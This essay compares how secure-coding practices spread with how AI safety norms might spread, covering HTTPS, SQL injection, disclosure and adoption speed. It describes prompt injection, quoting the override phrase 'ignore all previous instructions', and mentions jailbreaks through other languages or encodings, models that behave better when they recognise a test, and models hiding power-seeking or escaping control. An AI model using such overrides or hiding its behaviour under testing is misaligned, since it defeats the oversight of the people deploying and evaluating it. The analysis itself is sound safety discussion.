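Most of the supposed general causes of delay applied to HTTPS too. A site owner who didn't use it bore little of the harm when someone spied on a visitor, and few owners had studied the subject. These causes evidently don't set a fixed speed of adoption. HTTPS had three advantages over secure coding. A browser can immediately detect whether a site uses HTTPS, whereas nobody outside a company can see how its programmers build their database queries. A handful of browser makers could penalize millions of sites.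 Hosting companies could also add encryption without rewriting anybody's program.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of how governments and industry had handled them. None fits perfectly, and he thinks the right model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear controls are a reasonable guide if dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor, but genetic engineering is a better one if dangerous AI is easy to obtain. Vermeer finds that agreement on norms mattered in all four cases, but we can't tell from history which of them AI will resemble.

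It's more useful to compare individual AI practices with HTTPS. Publishing a safety framework shares the main advantage of HTTPS, since anyone can check whether a company has done it, and frameworks did spread quickly. Thorough testing before release is harder to check from outside. No company stands between AI developers and their users as Chrome does between websites and their readers, so a government would probably have to supply the pressure.

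### Which causes act on AI companies

Buyers of AI models are in much the same position as buyers of software. They can tell whether a model is useful, but they can rarely tell how well its maker tested it for dangerous abilities. The maker also suffers only part of the harm that a failure causes. In *Security Mindset*, elspood recalls working for organizations that treated a breach as a threat to their existence, while privately remembering that the retailer TJX's share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history and millions of dollars in fines. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for, which would make fines and lawsuits an even weaker deterrent.

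Courses on AI safety go out of date faster than courses on secure coding did. Shostack's 1996 advice to define the expected input and reject everything else is still sound. But a student who began a four-year degree in September 2022 started before ChatGPT was released and graduated when agents were writing most of the new code at Google. Much of what a university taught that student about AI safety would have been out of date by graduation. Frontier developers employ few enough people to train them in-house, so outdated courses matter more for the many firms that build products on other companies' models.

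Old AI systems should delay AI safety less than old code delayed secure coding. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. But a company can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a safety flaw in a popular downloadable model could stay in use as long as the flaw in old copies of Log4j.

The biggest difference is that far fewer people have to change their minds about AI safety. A few companies train the most capable models, and each has a chief executive who can give an order, as Microsoft's did when he made the SDL mandatory. elspood found that leaders' support for security, mainly through incentives, was the most reliable predictor of how many flaws an organization's software had. It helped to give bonuses to leaders whose teams had few flaws and fixed them fast. Most engineers never learned to think like an attacker,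 but results improved greatly once a team had one or two "champions" who did. elspood also asked teams to list three ways to misuse each new feature before they built it, such as paying a negative amount to get a refund.

This is one practitioner's experience, though it agrees with Witschey's survey, in which superiors' expectations and colleagues' example were among the strongest correlates of using security tools. It implies that AI safety practices will follow the incentives of perhaps a dozen leaders and will spread within a company wherever a research team has somebody who keeps imagining failures. The prediction would be wrong if companies with indifferent leaders were as careful as the rest. Safety practices could also be reversed suddenly, because a board that decides its rivals are too close can drop a commitment in one meeting, while a profession of millions would take far longer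 to abandon a habit.

### A flaw that still lacks a remedy

A mandate can spread a practice only if the practice already exists. SQL injection had a known remedy, but AI developers have no comparable remedy for prompt injection, a closely related flaw.

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, and the software adds the user's text to the end. In a prompt injection attack, that text contains instructions that the model may follow instead. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, 2025) trace the problem to the lack of a strict boundary between the system prompt and the user's text. They compare it with memory errors, where an attacker's data can also end up running as code. It is just as similar to SQL injection. However, the four stages of delay are very different for prompt injection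 than for these older flaws.

| Stage | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a remedy | Java already had one when the flaw became public in 1998 | A partial remedy came in July 2024, 22 months after the attack was in use |
| Agreeing that it is the right one | Fairly quick | Can't happen until a full remedy exists |
| Using it in new work | Slow, and incomplete in 2024 | Potentially quick, since a company can build it into its next model |
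| Replacing what exists | Slow, and some software never gets repaired | Quick for models a company runs itself, very hard for downloaded copies |

According to Williams-King and colleagues, from September 2022 a user could override any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models by telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Their examples are individual exchanges, so "any" may be too strong. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a defense that trains a model to give the system prompt priority over the user's text. This makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the model still receives both texts in one stream, with nothing like a parameterized query to keep them apart.

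The delay for prompt injection therefore comes almost entirely at the beginning, before a remedy exists. The thirty-year estimate for secure coding doesn't cover that stage, because it concerned people learning about practices that already worked. The main AI companies might adopt a complete remedy within months of its discovery, but without one, good intentions and strict mandates will produce only better partial fixes. Companies can still limit the damage by restricting what a model may do after it has read untrusted text, but this also makes the model less useful.

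Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers create more principled defenses. An attack takes so little effort that bloggers maintain lists of working ones, while a defense takes a lot of work and often fails against the next variant. They also object that developers add most safety training after a model has already learned from its main body of text, much as engineers added security to the internet after building it. Both approaches left gaps. For example, some models that refused a harmful request in English would accept it in another language or a simple encoding. If developers kept patching their models and those models resisted new attacks for years, that would count against the prediction. The examples come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

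The comparison with malware also applies to testing. Analysts often run suspicious programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer where the programs can do no harm. Some malware checks for signs of a simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds any. A parameterized query works the same way in testing and in real use, but a sufficiently capable model might recognize a test and behave better during it. Every developer could then adopt testing before release and still get false assurance from it.

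### How many failures developers can learn from

Programmers also had plenty of failures to learn from, including the long run of failed fixes for XSS. In elspood's view, alignment researchers probably won't see many real examples of each kind of failure, because the first serious one could kill everybody, so they will have to imagine examples instead.

That argument is strong for the worst failures but weak for ordinary ones. Prompt injection has already supplied many examples, and companies can study chatbots that encourage self-harm or agents that exceed their instructions without risking extinction. The disagreement is about whether small failures resemble large ones closely enough for developers to learn the right lesson from them. Developers may get repeated examples if a model that would seize power first makes clumsy, visible attempts, but they won't if it behaves well until it is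 capable of succeeding.

elspood considers security far easier than alignment, and it is still unsolved. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, elspood found them for only about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities. Most worked by taking dangerous functions away from programmers, which elspood doubts AI researchers would accept. The comparison of difficulty is a judgment that nobody can measure, but it has a sound basis. A security engineer can usually say what a program should refuse to do, while AI researchers don't yet know how to write down everything they want from a very capable system.

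Even when engineers know exactly what they want, high reliability is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates that typical professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines and that NASA got one program of 400,000 lines down to 0.01 per thousand. That is about 4 bugs in the whole program, rather than 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on the program, or $75 a line each year, and could justify the cost because a failure might destroy a mission. AI companies could decide that their risks justify similar spending, but they would first need methods that do for a trained model what NASA's do for a program.

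### Standards and openness

Baker begins his history in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once. Military and intelligence agencies wanted to know how to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts answered that agencies should set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer sixty years later, though not a very good one, and he blames politics and policy for much of the disappointment.

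Baker's history suggests that AI standards will arrive, that companies will pass the tests, and that serious weaknesses will remain. The Common Criteria fit this pattern, since vendors chose and paid the laboratories that examined their products. HTTPS is an exception because its requirement was narrow and every browser checked it automatically on every visit, so a site owner couldn't choose a lenient examiner. An AI standard that covered something that specific would probably do better than Baker's history implies, but few of the properties that matter most in a powerful model are so easy to check.

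The spread of openness in security suggests that establishing AI safety norms will be a long fight, with some hope of success. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how security researchers came to reject the idea that hiding a system's design is enough to protect it. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Software companies resisted for decades when outsiders published flaws in their products. Researchers and companies gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Many companies now pay for such reports.

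Hall and colleagues see the same arguments starting again over AI, though they don't forecast how fast AI companies will become more open. Regulators, researchers and users are asking for transparency, but AI developers mostly haven't joined them. If AI follows the precedent of security, norms of openness would form through years of conflict, driven by outsiders who find embarrassing flaws. Hall and colleagues also think institutions can make openness routine for technologies people can't avoid, even when customers don't demand it. Their view would look too pessimistic if AI companies opened themselves to scrutiny without outside pressure.

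Coordinated disclosure may work badly for AI, though, because it relies on the maker being able to fix the flaw before publication. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness in a model, whoever finds it must either keep quiet indefinitely or publish instructions for an attack that still works. Publication helped software security partly because it pushed companies to fix flaws they could have fixed earlier.

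### Whether slow norms leave enough time

Even if AI safety norms take decades, they might arrive in time. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI itself will spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the long process of organizations learning to use those products. Electric power took about forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

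Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is one of the things that slow the adoption of AI. They examined about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models fail in ways that tests miss. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous uses of AI to spread slowly, which leaves institutions time to adapt.

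The history of software partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor. Insecure software spread worldwide for thirty years while secure coding lagged behind. Caution slowed adoption in fields like medicine, where a regulator could refuse approval or an injured patient could sue, but it did little to slow WordPress plugins, whose developers faced neither risk. Coding agents are another difficult case for their argument, since many developers already use them every day despite the flaws in the agents' code. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that daily use is weak evidence of how much work people have handed over, a distinction they draw for generative AI in general.

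A more basic disagreement is over whether AI can do serious harm before it is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of research. That is plausible for bad medical predictions or unfair loan decisions, where the harm grows with the number of users. But one determined attacker could do serious harm with a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities, and a model that escapes its developer's control might do so without any customers. To prevent such harms, a few companies need safety practices in place before the model is finished, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy gives them no extra time.
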